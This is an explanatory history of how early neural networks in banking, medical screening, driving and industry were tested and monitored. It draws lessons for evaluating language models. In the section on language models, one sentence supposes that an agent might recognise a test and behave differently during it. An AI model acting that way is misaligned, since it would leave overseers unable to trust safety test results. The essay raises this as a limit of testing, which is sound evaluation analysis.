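# How the first deployed neural networks were validated, monitored and retrained, and what carries over to modern AI

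## The first deployed networks and why they needed watching

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) recalls that practical successes with hard tasks came only in the mid-1980s. Within about ten years, banks were using networks to spot stolen cards and read cheques, laboratories to recheck cervical smears, chemical plants to estimate their chimney emissions, and electricity companies to forecast demand. Researchers also built networks that steered a van and helped to fly a fighter aircraft.

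Nobody had written down what these networks would do in a given case, so their operators had to find out by testing them and keep checking while they ran. Operators of today's language models, which are far larger neural networks trained on text to answer open-ended requests, are in much the same position.

### How examples became a fixed program

Most networks of the period were feed-forward: numbers enter at one end, pass through layers of simple processing elements, and leave at the other end. Each element does the same small calculation. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the transfer function:

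z = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and z is the element's output. Because f is usually not a straight line, a network can represent relationships that a weighted sum alone cannot. Engineers call the elements between the input and output layers hidden elements.

Training sets the weights. Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues (1998), in *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, a patent belonging to the software company HNC, reduce it to three steps. The computer feeds an example through the network, compares the output with the desired output, and changes the weights to shrink the error. It repeats this until further rounds bring no improvement. To choose the direction of each change, it calculates how a small increase in each weight would alter the error, and then moves the weight a little the other way:

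new w = old w − ε × ∂E/∂w

E is the average error over the training data, the examples used to fit the weights, and ε is a small step size. Back-propagation, which made this workable for networks with hidden layers, computes the slope of E with respect to every weight in one sweep from the output back to the input.

ALVINN, a small neural network built by Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to follow roads from a person's driving. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how the computer shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 points, giving 960 inputs. These fed 5 hidden units, which fed 30 outputs running from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, and the person's steering served as the desired output. Because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, this provided no examples of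 getting back to it. The software therefore made 14 shifted copies of every image, as if the van had strayed, and corrected the steering direction for each. It also kept a stock of 200 examples and replaced only 15 at a time, since a long straight stretch could otherwise have taught the network to steer straight ahead everywhere. Training took about fifty rounds, or five minutes of driving.

After training, operators usually froze the network by storing its weights and no longer changing them. In HNC's design, the computer saves a description of the trained network before it begins to score current transactions. A frozen network keeps giving the same output for the same input, so earlier test results still describe the program in use. However, it cannot adjust when conditions change. Two of the systems below were exceptions: an electricity forecaster that kept adjusting itself and a flight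 controller that learned during flight.

### What the weights did not show

Before networks, a bank might catch fraud with a written rule that flagged an account if, for example, the number of purchases and the money spent both passed set limits. Anyone can read such a rule and work out which accounts it will flag. Gopinathan and colleagues preferred a network because such rules compare one variable at a time with a limit and miss how variables act together. Combining variables also makes a network hard to read, because its answer depends on thousands of weights acting together and no single weight has a meaning that a reader could check.

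ALVINN with its 5 hidden elements had 4,950 weights, few enough to print. In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) drew the weights of individual hidden elements as pictures and tried to interpret them. One element looked like a detector for a road on the left of the image, and its output favoured a sharp left turn, but it also responded weakly to a road slightly right of centre. Another seemed to detect the left edge of the road, but it also had large weights from the far right of the image, which he could not explain. He concluded that such diagrams give only a "gross explanation" of a single element. They could not show how several elements combined to produce a steering direction.

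Pomerleau made this concession while arguing against the view that networks are black boxes, which makes it more telling. His better method, sensitivity analysis, varied the position and angle of the road in the input images and recorded how each hidden element responded. This is a kind of testing, and it covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. Retraining also makes an interpretation out of date. The same program developed detectors for whole roads when trained on roads of one width, and detectors for edges when trained on roads of many widths. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, had reported much the same dependence on training conditions four years earlier.

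HNC's design gave the fraud analyst reason codes, which name the variables that contributed most to a score. The codes explain one account's score on one day, and an operator could not use them to predict next week's scores.

### The systems

Card-fraud networks scored transactions by how likely they were to be fraudulent. HNC introduced its commercial product, Falcon, in 1992, according to *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (Horan, 2014), written by an executive at FICO, the company that later sold Falcon. Citigroup began using another network the same year, and its builder believes it was the first in production at a major bank (*Building neural networks*).

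LeCun and colleagues describe a cheque reader that found and read the amount written in numerals. The equipment maker NCR sold it as part of its cheque-reading line, and US banks began using it in June 1996.

Neuromedical Systems' PAPNET helped laboratories recheck cervical smears they had already reported as negative. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, approved it in November 1995 and published the notice, *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System*, in 1996. The FDA's database entry, *PAPNET Testing System*, lists the approval as withdrawn in June 2009.

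Some industrial plants replaced the instrument that analyses chimney gas with a neural network that estimated emissions from other plant readings. The patent *Virtual continuous emission monitoring system with sensor validation* calls this a virtual sensor and adds a second network to detect faulty input sensors. Pavilion Technologies of Austin, Texas, sold a commercial version as Software CEM.

Electricity companies need an hourly forecast of demand, or load. One forecaster built from several small networks had reached 20 US utilities when its developers published *An adaptive modular artificial neural network hourly load forecaster and its implementation*, though only "several of them" were using it on-line. By its third version, ANNSTLF, it had reached 35 utilities in the United States and Canada (Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam, *ANNSTLF*, 1998). It needed a separate method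 to forecast demand on holidays.

ALVINN and NASA's F-15 were research vehicles, not products. ALVINN drove the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. The F-15 was a heavily modified test aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes its 2006 flights, during which its network learned to compensate for failures that engineers had deliberately introduced. Evidence from the two vehicles needs some care because neither met anything like the variety of cases that a bank's network met in a week. ALVINN's early runs covered half a mile at most, and the F-15 was monitored from a control room. But their builders had no product to sell and wrote freely about what went wrong.

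### Words for errors and for change

A label is the true answer for a case. HNC's labels came from a database that recorded which accounts had suffered fraud and when. A threshold is the score at which the system's action changes, such as the cutoff above which HNC's design flags an account for an analyst.

A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, such as an honest cardholder's holiday shopping. A false negative is a case that the system should have flagged but didn't. In cervical screening, this is an abnormal smear reported as normal, and Koss, Sherman and colleagues point out in *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears* that such an error may end in disability or death. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Gopinathan and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for the older written rules. One pair of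 limits catches 20% of frauds with 200 false positives for each fraud, while another catches only 8% but with 20 false positives for each fraud.

A novel input is one unlike the training data, so nothing in the network's training constrains its answer. Pomerleau at first trained ALVINN on artificial road images. When the roads in those images curved less than the real test road, the network could not handle a sharp bend. It still produced a steering direction, as it would for any image.

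Input drift is a change over time in the kinds of cases a network receives. For example, according to Horan's history of card fraud, online shopping barely existed in 1992 but was common enough by 1999 for the industry to build separate fraud models for it. A network trained on in-store purchases would have received more and more purchases of a kind absent from its training data.

Concept drift is a change over time in the right answer for a given kind of case. If a burner at a plant wears out, for example, emissions may rise while fuel flow and temperature read exactly as before. An engineer who watches only the inputs can notice a change such as online purchases appearing in a stream of card transactions, but won't notice the worn burner's effect until someone measures the chimney gas again. The patent *Emission monitoring system* provides for periodic checks with a portable sensor in case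 the plant has changed and the model no longer represents it.

### Four questions for an operator

Every operator had to work out whether the network was good enough to release, whether it could handle a given case, whether the world had changed since training, and what would happen when it was wrong. The difficulty of each question varied greatly from system to system.

Low error on the training data says little about fitness for release, since the weights were fitted to those very examples. LeCun and colleagues call that figure "of little interest" and estimate performance in the field with a holdout test, that is, a test on labelled cases kept out of training. They also give a rule for how far the two figures tend to lie apart:

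E(test) − E(train) ≈ k(h/P)^α

P is the number of training examples, h measures the complexity of the network, k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. More examples narrow the gap and a more complex network widens it. The rule assumes that test cases and training cases come from the same source, so it does not account for drift.

Knowing whether a network can handle a case is most useful when there is time to do something else. A cheque reader can reject an unclear cheque, passing the image to a person instead of answering. A road-following network has no time to do this, because a vehicle at 50 miles per hour covers nearly 75 feet in a second, as Pomerleau notes.

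The time it took to detect a change in conditions depended on how soon operators could check the network's output against the true answer. A utility could check a load forecast within hours, once customers had used the electricity. A plant could check an estimate whenever it paid for a measurement. A bank might not learn that a charge was fraudulent until the cardholder read the monthly statement and disputed it, and by then the thief could have switched methods.

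The job designers gave a network often determined how much harm its errors could do. PAPNET was approved to recheck smears that people had already called negative, as an addition to the laboratory's ordinary quality control. A miss by PAPNET therefore left the patient with the result she already had, as long as the laboratory did not relax its other checks. The F-15 needed a fallback for when its network should not be trusted. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes an automatic return to conventional control laws whenever the aircraft left set limits.

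### The surviving sources

Patents are the most detailed sources on the commercial systems and the easiest to misread. The patent by Gopinathan and colleagues describes a system that monitors its own performance and builds a new model when performance falls below a set level. This is good evidence that HNC's engineers had thought about declining performance by September 1992, when they filed, but not that any bank ran the check. The patent presents its "preferred embodiments" as illustrations, so the monitoring scheme should be read as a design.

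Vendor statements establish that a product existed and that somebody bought it. Chemical Online, a trade outlet, announced that Chevron Chemical would pay $2.17 million over three years for Pavilion's emissions software at a plant in Texas. The Chevron engineer quoted there is confident, but because of other Pavilion products at the site. Horan reports that card fraud in the United States fell from about 0.18% of payments in 1992 to about 0.05% in 2014. He credits anti-fraud technology in general, and the figures don't separate the effect of neural networks from everything else that changed in those 22 years.

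Regulators' files are better evidence of performance because the vendor did not decide alone what to disclose, but they also have gaps. FDA kept its summary of the PAPNET data on file for anyone who requested it in writing. EPA, the US environmental regulator, based its rule for emissions software, *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), on accuracy tests of installed systems. It placed the tests in a public docket but withheld confidential business information.

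Technical reports, theses and journal papers contain most of the recorded failures and nearly all of the reasoning. Their authors were usually judging their own work, and even a careful paper can be imprecise about how much a system was used. LeCun and colleagues say in their introduction that the cheque reader processed millions of cheques a month, but their abstract and results say millions a day. Either figure means heavy use, but neither shows how many cheques the system misread.

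## Testing a network that has no written specification

Testers of ordinary software start from a functional specification, which describes what the program should do with each kind of input. People generally use a neural network when nobody knows the exact rule linking inputs to the right output, so its developers can't write a full specification and need something else to test against.

Lloyd's Register, a certification company whose main business was shipping, anticipated this problem in the mid-1990s. It expected networks to spread into safety-related equipment, but its software assessors had no method for judging them. It asked Aston University in Birmingham for one, and *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) describes the result. Much of the detail comes from Paven's master's thesis, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural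 Systems* (1996), written during the project. Paven explains that Lloyd's Register hoped for a new market but could also be liable if a system it had certified failed. The company kept the guidelines confidential, but the thesis contains the good-practice rules from which the team derived them.

The method covers networks that sort cases into classes or estimate a number, and whose weights stay fixed after training. The team estimated that these made up 70–80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control. The team excluded networks that keep learning after installation and networks that control a machine directly, because both raised problems it had not solved.

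### What took the place of the specification

Nabney and colleagues use a marine engine to illustrate how developing a neural network differs from conventional programming. A conventional programmer would work out the equations for the engine's physics and program a simulation of them, in principle without touching an engine. A network developer instead trains a network on data recorded from a real engine.

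On this view, the training software is like a compiler, which turns readable source code into machine code, and the weights are like the machine code. Assessors can check the training software by ordinary methods because it is fairly small and fully specified. The weights have no readable source, so assessors have to judge them statistically, by how often and how badly the network errs. Nabney and colleagues thought this might be an advantage, since safety engineers already state many requirements as limits on the probability of failure.

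Paven therefore replaced the functional specification with something like a list of limits. The developer describes the task in plain language and sets a tolerable error rate, for example recognising handwritten characters with at most a 1% chance of error. The list also gives the type and range of each input where possible, the required speed, and any input or output values that could put the equipment in a dangerous state. Accuracy limits can be stricter where the danger is greater. In one of Paven's examples, the error margin is 5% of the predicted value in normal operation but only 1% above 100°C.

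Nobody can predict a network's accuracy before training it, so developers are tempted to build the network first and then choose a target they know it can meet. Testing against such a target can't show that the network is inadequate. Nabney and colleagues suggest working out minimum performance at the start from safety arguments and from costs and benefits, then making the specification more precise after a feasibility study. The developers of both projects they assessed had skipped this.

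### From raw data to a running system

The lifecycle has six stages: problem definition, data collection, preliminary data analysis, model development, integration with other software, and operation and maintenance. Developers often have to go back a stage, usually because they need more data.

Collecting and preparing data can take up to 40% of development time. Changing the training data changes what the network will do, so assessors treat the data as part of the program and expect the same control over it as over other project documents. Paven wanted developers to collect data under the conditions in which the network would run and to check whether anyone had changed the measuring method along the way.

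Cleaning the data can do damage too. A rare machine fault may look just like a recording error, and if the developer deletes it, the network never learns to recognise the fault. If a sensor stops reporting above a certain value, discarding incomplete records discards the extreme cases. Filling the gaps with average values can also cause errors, and a developer who fills gaps in the test data the same way may never see them.

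Some inputs have more than one right answer. A vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a network trained in the usual way would learn the average of the two and steer at the obstacle. To find such cases before training, Paven proposed comparing each example with its nearest neighbour. If two nearly identical inputs have very different answers, either the measurements are poor or the input has more than one right answer. He had tried this only on small artificial problems.

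During model development, the developer also trains simple models, because the network is worth using only if it beats a plain linear formula. Training starts from random weights, and some starting points lead to much worse networks than others, so the developer trains the network several times. The developer must record the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, for each run and for the random division of the data, because nobody could rebuild the network that passed the tests without these seeds.

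Paven called for a training set, a validation set of separate labelled cases for choosing among the trained networks, and a holdout test set left untouched until the end. If a developer compares fifty networks on the same cases and picks the best, that network's score is partly due to luck, so the developer needs fresh cases to measure how well it performs.

Validation continues once the system is running. Paven's rules require checks on whether the mix of incoming cases has changed, whether the network still meets its accuracy limits, and whether its estimates have become consistently too high or too low. New equipment requires a fresh analysis, as does copying the network to a second site, because a network that works in one plant may be wrong for another.

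### Error bars and failures without warning

An error bar is a range around the network's output that probably contains the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a range of 2σ on either side should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The width has two main sources:

σ²(x) = σ²(noise) + σ²(weights, x)

The first term is the scatter in the measurements. The second is uncertainty about the weights, which grows for inputs x where training data were sparse, so a wide error bar can also indicate a novel input. To check the error bars, the developer counts how many true values in the test data fall inside them. If 95% error bars contain only 80% of the true values, they are too narrow.

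Paven also used error bars to estimate how often a machine would enter a dangerous state with no warning from the network. Suppose an engine breaks above a certain speed and a network estimates that speed. If any part of the error bar crosses the limit, the operator gets a warning. The network misses the danger when the whole bar lies on the safe side but the true speed is over the limit. Over N representative inputs, the estimated rate is:

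P(missed danger) ≈ (1/N) × Σ P(true value over the limit, given xᵢ)

The sum includes only inputs whose whole error bar is on the safe side of the limit. If the errors are normally distributed, an input whose bar just reaches the limit contributes about 2.3%, and one whose estimate is 3σ below the limit contributes about 0.13%.

This calculation needs no labels, so a developer can run it on every recorded input. But it assumes the error bars are correct. If the measurements scatter more at high speed than the developer assumed, the result will make the engine look safer than it is.

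### Questar and the engine controller

Questar, a product developed by Oxford University with Oxford Instruments, used an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect sleep disorders. An expert needed about an hour to score one night's recording by hand in 30-second steps. Questar scored it in one-second steps and took ten seconds. It estimated the probability that the patient was awake, in dreaming sleep or in deep sleep, and combined these estimates into a single wakefulness score between −1 and 1.

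The developers tested the network on 7,200 samples and in diagnostic trials under clinical conditions. Its scores agreed with one expert's about as closely as a second expert's did. Nabney and colleagues called the testing "commendably thorough", and Paven confirmed that the developers had recorded their random seeds and could retrain the final version.

The 7,200 samples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If each was one second of EEG, they add up to two hours of sleep, and one second of sleep is much like the next. The experts' judgments were also an uncertain standard, since by Paven's account 80% agreement between two clinicians counted as very good.

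The assessors found that Questar tended to class novel data as wakefulness, and that the live system did not check for such data. A clinician would have no obvious reason to doubt this result, because wakefulness is plausible in someone with a sleep disorder. Error bars could have given a warning, but the developers' error bars were unreliable on new data. No one had tested whether different makes of EEG recorder gave different readings.

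Questar's training data also contained equal numbers of cases from each class, whereas real nights do not. The standard correction is to multiply each output by that class's real share of cases, divide by its share of the training data, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In an invented example with two classes, a network trained on equal numbers gives wakefulness a 50% chance, but patients are awake for only 10% of the night. The corrected figure is 10%. Questar's developers had not made this correction. They had an acceptable reason, according to Paven, but had not written it down.

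Paven lists as a strength the developers' decision to collect data only from healthy young women who volunteered, but it looks more like a weakness. The developers reasoned that age, sex and health don't affect the EEG features that Questar used. That may be true, but the product was meant for people with sleep disorders, and Paven's own rules require developers to check this kind of prior knowledge.

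The performance targets came only at the end of the project, and the main developer told the assessors that the specification had not been used much. Nobody had asked clinicians how serious each kind of mistake would be. According to Paven, the developers should have treated Questar as safety-critical, because a person with an undetected sleep disorder may fall asleep while driving.

The second case was a prototype that Aston was developing with the French company SAGEM. Ignition timing in car engines is set from tables that engineers fill in by experiment, and a simple formula estimates the values in between. The project aimed to replace that formula with a network. The developers had explored error bars carefully, but they had not ranked their objectives, and their early findings were scattered through notebooks. They had also assumed, without checking, that the noise followed a bell curve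 of the same width everywhere.

Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors could validate a well-developed network about as effectively as conventional software, but their two case studies offer limited support for this. One of the systems was unfinished and came from the same university as the method, and the paper gives no count of failures in service for either system. The Questar assessment is better evidence for a narrower claim, that outside assessors with a checklist can find serious gaps in a product that has done well in its tests.

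The team also admitted that it had few useful tests of data quality, on which everything else depended. A second master's student, Fischer (1997), took up that problem in another thesis titled *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, but had no time for further case studies.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a network gets through n test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

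(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. 300 cases without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, with 95% confidence, and 3,000 support a claim that it is under 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the developer would need roughly 4,700 cases in total to get back to 0.1%.

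A small test can also reject a good network. Suppose Paven's handwriting reader, which has an error limit of 1%, had to read 300 characters without a mistake to pass. A network with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail this test 78% of the time. A larger test that allowed a few mistakes would be fairer.

For very dangerous equipment, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. One of Paven's sample requirements allows one major failure in 100 million hours. To show by testing alone that a system meets this requirement, a developer would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

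The bound holds only if future cases resemble the test cases. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 clean cases were of some unusual kind. Those 30 show only that the failure rate for that kind is under about 10%. If that kind grows from 1% of the work to 20%, the overall failure rate could reach about 2%, twenty times the original bound, and still be consistent with the test results.

Independence matters just as much. A developer can learn little about the next sleeper from thousands of consecutive seconds recorded from a few sleepers. Reusing the test set also makes it more likely that some network will pass by luck. If a team tries 20 unrelated networks whose true failure rates are all exactly at the 3/n limit, the chance that at least one passes without an error is about 64%. No test can be more exact than its labels, so if experts disagree about a fifth of the cases, an error rate of 0.1% has no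 clear meaning.

### Why networks stayed in advisory roles

A careful assessment may show that a simpler method would do. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox, 2001) summarises a two-year programme in which the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, the computer services company EDS and 24 international companies based in the UK tried using networks to monitor and control industrial processes. The work included detecting faults in a vitrification process, which turns material into glass, and controlling a petrol engine. Networks could improve such systems, but how much depended on the problem, and in many applications a network might not be justified. Paven had likewise advised developers to prefer a conventional algorithm wherever an efficient one existed.

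In the same year Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of safety-related networks for the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator. Kurd and Kelly cite his report for the range of these uses in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. They themselves argue that networks in such systems had only been used to give advice because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for them.

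Network developers lacked a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British military software standards required evidence for it from both testing and analysis of how the program works, and network developers could provide only test results. Paven, for example, had recommended letting several different networks vote, and cited an experiment in which voting raised accuracy from 98.40% for the best single network to 98.51%. Kurd and Kelly regarded an improvement like that as only a better test score, because it doesn't show an assessor what any of the networks has learned or which dangerous mistakes remain.

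They proposed four criteria instead:

- The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning does not spoil answers that were right before.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

For the first, they wanted analysis of the individual weights and elements. Pomerleau's attempt to read the 5 hidden elements of his road-following network suggests how difficult that would be. The last is more practical, because a developer can put fixed bounds on the output without understanding the network.

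Kurd and Kelly did not apply their criteria to a working network, and their historical explanation is only partly convincing. They show that a safety case was missing, but not that its absence kept networks from being used more widely. Lennox's result suggests another reason, that in many plants a network wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the effort. The 3/n rule does support their view of the limits of testing. A few thousand test cases may be enough for a cheque reader that passes doubtful cheques to a person, but they can't come close to demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100 million hours. A developer who needs that level of safety has to get most of the evidence for it from something other than testing.

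### What a developer of language models can use

A company that uses a language model for one narrow job, such as sorting insurance letters, can follow almost all of Paven's rules. It can set a tolerable error rate for each kind of letter before it starts, collect real letters as they arrive, and hold some back for a final test. It would record the model version, instructions and settings as well as random seeds, so that others could repeat the test.

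The company that trains the model has a harder job, because users can ask for anything and no list of input ranges can cover every request. Developers now publish their pre-release tests in reports called system cards. The nearest equivalent to a target set in advance is a danger threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give serious help to somebody making a biological weapon.

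Anthropic had a threshold of this kind in place before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the system card, Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. In the 1990s, a network that could not be shown to meet its target would have failed its assessment, whereas these models went on sale with extra safeguards. Setting the threshold beforehand still had some value, because it made the doubt visible and tied it to stronger safeguards. But both companies write their own thresholds and can revise them, while Lloyd's Register was meant to judge other people's systems.

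Tests also lose their usefulness sooner than they used to. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. To judge whether the model had crossed the next threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff rather than on a numerical target and an untouched test set.

Keeping test data separate has also become harder. Questar's developers could put their test recordings in a separate file, but a language model learns from a large part of the public internet, where people post and discuss test questions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes filters that remove known test questions from the training data, and reports signs that some questions from a mathematics competition got through. Private, newly written questions are less likely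 to be in the training data, but outsiders cannot check them.

The 3/n rule applies unchanged to language models, and developers could easily report it. If an agent completes 3,000 varied test tasks without a harmful action, its developer can claim a rate below 0.1%. At a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 1,000 harmful actions. If the 3,000 runs were 30 tasks repeated a hundred times each, the bound is nearer to 10%, because the result is little evidence of how the agent would handle other tasks. Even the 10% bound assumes that users bring tasks like those in the test, and that the agent does not recognise the test and behave differently in it. Some users will violate the first assumption by searching for whatever makes the agent fail.

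## Medical screening: approval trials and results in practice

In medical screening, a neural network usually picks out suspicious cells or areas of an image, and a person decides what they mean. The network can fail to show an abnormality, and the person can dismiss one that it has shown. For a patient with an abnormality:

P(found) = P(network shows it) × P(person recognises it, if shown)

In an invented example, the network shows the reviewer abnormal cells from 95% of abnormal smears, and the reviewer recognises them in 80% of those smears. The laboratory then finds 76% of abnormal smears, although a test of the network alone would give 95%. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that a reviewer who relies on the computer will look less carefully at whatever it did not pick out. Developers can measure these effects only by testing the network together with the people who will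 use it.

### How PAPNET divided the work

A cervical smear is a layer of cells that a doctor or nurse scrapes from the cervix and spreads on a glass slide. It contains a few hundred thousand cells, of which only a handful may be abnormal. According to *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (Bengtsson and Malm, 2014), a laboratory worker typically spends 5 to 10 minutes searching about 1,000 fields of view under the microscope.

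Engineers had tried to automate this search decades before PAPNET. An American machine called the Cytoanalyzer measured the size and darkness of cell nuclei, but it misclassified clumps of blood cells, mucus and overlapping cells as cancer. The project failed in the early 1960s because it flagged every smear as suspicious. Even a much better machine that wrongly flagged only one normal cell in 10,000 would flag 30 cells on a normal slide of 300,000.

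PAPNET's designers got round this by leaving the decision about each slide to a person. An automated microscope first searched the slide at low resolution. A conventional algorithm then sorted the objects it found, and a neural network ranked the remaining ones by how abnormal they looked. The computer saved the highest-ranking images. Bengtsson and Malm put the number saved at 64, while Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt (1996), in *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*, report 128 for the version they used in a Sydney laboratory.

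A cytologist, a specialist in examining cells, looked through these images on a screen. If any cell seemed abnormal, the cytologist checked the slide under a microscope. Normal slides produced images too, so most of the job was dismissing harmless cells. The slides were scanned outside the laboratory. Those from Sydney went to Hong Kong, and the images came back on disk or tape.

### The evidence for approval

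Neuromedical Systems applied for US approval in September 1994. The Gray Sheet's trade report *Neuromedical Systems, Inc* describes an 18-month trial in ten laboratories, with 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients. The ten-laboratory results that Koss and colleagues published in 1997 probably come from the same trial, although the published totals are smaller.

Koss and colleagues started with 228 women who had cervical cancer or a serious precancerous change, confirmed by biopsy. They retrieved 487 earlier smears from these women, all of which the laboratories had reported as negative. With PAPNET, reviewers found missed abnormalities in 72 of the women, or 31.6%. Without the borderline categories on which experts often disagree, the figure was 44 women, or 19.3%. The researchers also ran 9,666 consecutive negative smears as controls and found precancerous changes in 127, or 1.3%.

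These results are good evidence that laboratories were missing abnormal smears, but weaker evidence for the network, because any careful second look would have found some of the same cases. Koss and colleagues found that PAPNET increased the yield of quality-control rechecking 5.1 times, but they compared it with the past records of several laboratories, not with a second manual reading of the same slides. US law required laboratories to recheck only 10% of negative smears by hand. If yield means the total number of missed cases found, part of the gain may have come from checking more slides.

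The FDA's decision to limit PAPNET to rechecking fits this evidence. Laboratories had already reported every smear in the study by Koss and colleagues as negative, so the results could not show how PAPNET would perform on unread slides, which would include obvious cancers as well as subtle ones.

Rechecking slides could prevent only some false negatives. AHRQ's *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, the summary of a US government evidence review, attributes about two-thirds of them to sampling, meaning that the abnormal cells never reached the slide, and the remaining third to readers overlooking them. The least biased studies put the sensitivity of the ordinary smear test, the share of abnormal cases it catches, at 51%. On those figures, a reader who never overlooked anything would raise sensitivity only to about 67%.

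In the full report, McCrory, Matchar and Bastian (1999) write that the FDA had approved PAPNET and two rival products because they improved sensitivity. Their effect on specificity, the share of healthy cases that a test correctly identifies as healthy, was still uncertain. To measure specificity properly, researchers have to examine women with normal-looking smears as well as those with abnormal ones. The reviewers found only one PAPNET study that had done this and met their other requirements.

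### AutoPap and the right to skip a human reader

NeoPath made a competing machine, AutoPap. Sources disagree about whether it used neural networks. Bengtsson and Malm say it did, but the US reviewers describe its classifier as algorithmic. NeoPath also began with quality control. AutoPap scored slides that people had called negative, and the laboratory set a threshold so that staff rechecked the highest-scoring 10%, 15% or 20%. According to AHRQ, rechecking the top 10–15% should catch 70–80% of the slides with missed abnormalities. A random 10% sample would catch about 10% of them.

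AutoPap was also cheaper, partly because laboratories could run it themselves. CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* gives a price of $30 to $40 for each smear rechecked with PAPNET and an additional $8 to $12 for AutoPap.

NeoPath then asked FDA to let AutoPap read slides first and pass some without human review. FDA's advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996. Medtech Insight's *In Brief* reports that the company amended its application in August 1997 with prospective data from about 31,500 slides. In a prospective study, researchers fix the method before collecting new cases, so they can't choose slides on which the machine is known to do well.

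In 1998, the FDA approved AutoPap for a new use, primary Pap smear screening. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a prospective study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap reduced both false negatives and false positives compared with standard practice at the time. Under the approval, AutoPap could pass up to 25% of slides as normal, and laboratory staff read the rest.

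AutoPap's errors became more serious in its new role as first reader, because no human read the slides it passed. By the 3/n rule, researchers need about 3,000 passed slides with no abnormalities to claim a miss rate below one in 1,000. If the machine passes a quarter of slides, the trial needs about 12,000 in total. Researchers also have to confirm that the passed slides are normal, so McCrory and colleagues wanted them to perform colposcopy, a direct examination of the cervix, on a random sample of women with negative results.

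### PAPNET in working laboratories

Farnsworth and colleagues used PAPNET to recheck every smear that their Sydney laboratory called normal between January and September 1995. Of 54,658 smears, they reclassified 266 as abnormal, or about one in 205. This raised the laboratory's count of abnormal smears by 7%, while the manufacturer claimed increases of up to 30%. The reviewers classed 17 of the 266 as high-grade, and biopsies confirmed 15 of those. Biopsies also found high-grade changes in seven women whose smears the reviewers had classed as milder.

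For anyone planning a test, the most useful figure is the share of cases that each cytologist sent back to the microscope for a check, which ranged from 10% to 90%. All the cytologists were looking at images chosen by the same network, so the network's accuracy alone could not have predicted the laboratory's workload. These differences in caution probably also affected how many abnormalities each cytologist missed, although the study did not measure that.

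Timothy O'Leary of the US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology studied what PAPNET would add to very careful manual work. His team manually reread 5,478 smears that had passed as normal, then ran them through PAPNET. According to OncoLink, the reviewers could pass 71% as negative without going back to the microscope. Relias Media's *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned* reports one additional abnormal smear for every 913 examined, or six in all. PAPNET cost about $50 a slide, compared with $3 for manual rechecking, so each additional abnormal smear cost roughly $46,000 to find. Some of these smears contained cells of uncertain significance that might never have become dangerous.

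The manufacturer objected that military women were younger and healthier than average, which O'Leary disputed. It also pointed out that PAPNET had found abnormalities even after double manual rechecking. This second objection to the cost figure is fair, because an ordinary laboratory would have missed more abnormalities for PAPNET to find.

A British trial tested PAPNET as the first reader. In *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears*, Bosanquet (1999) reports on 21,700 smears that staff read both with and without PAPNET. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 82% with PAPNET and 83% without, but the average time for each smear fell from 10.4 minutes to 3.9. Specificity was 77% with PAPNET and only 42% without. The 42% figure comes from 3,204 mostly abnormal smears that the researchers chose to send to independent experts, so it does not mean that conventional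 reading flagged most healthy women.

The most informative test was run by Finland's national screening programme, which from 1999 randomly assigned a third of the women in participating areas to PAPNET-assisted reading and two-thirds to conventional reading. After 777,144 invitations, Nieminen, Kotaniemi-Talonen and colleagues found 11% more confirmed precancers in the PAPNET group (*Randomized evaluation trial on automation-assisted screening for cervical cancer*, 2007). They noted that the gain was smaller than in studies without random assignment.

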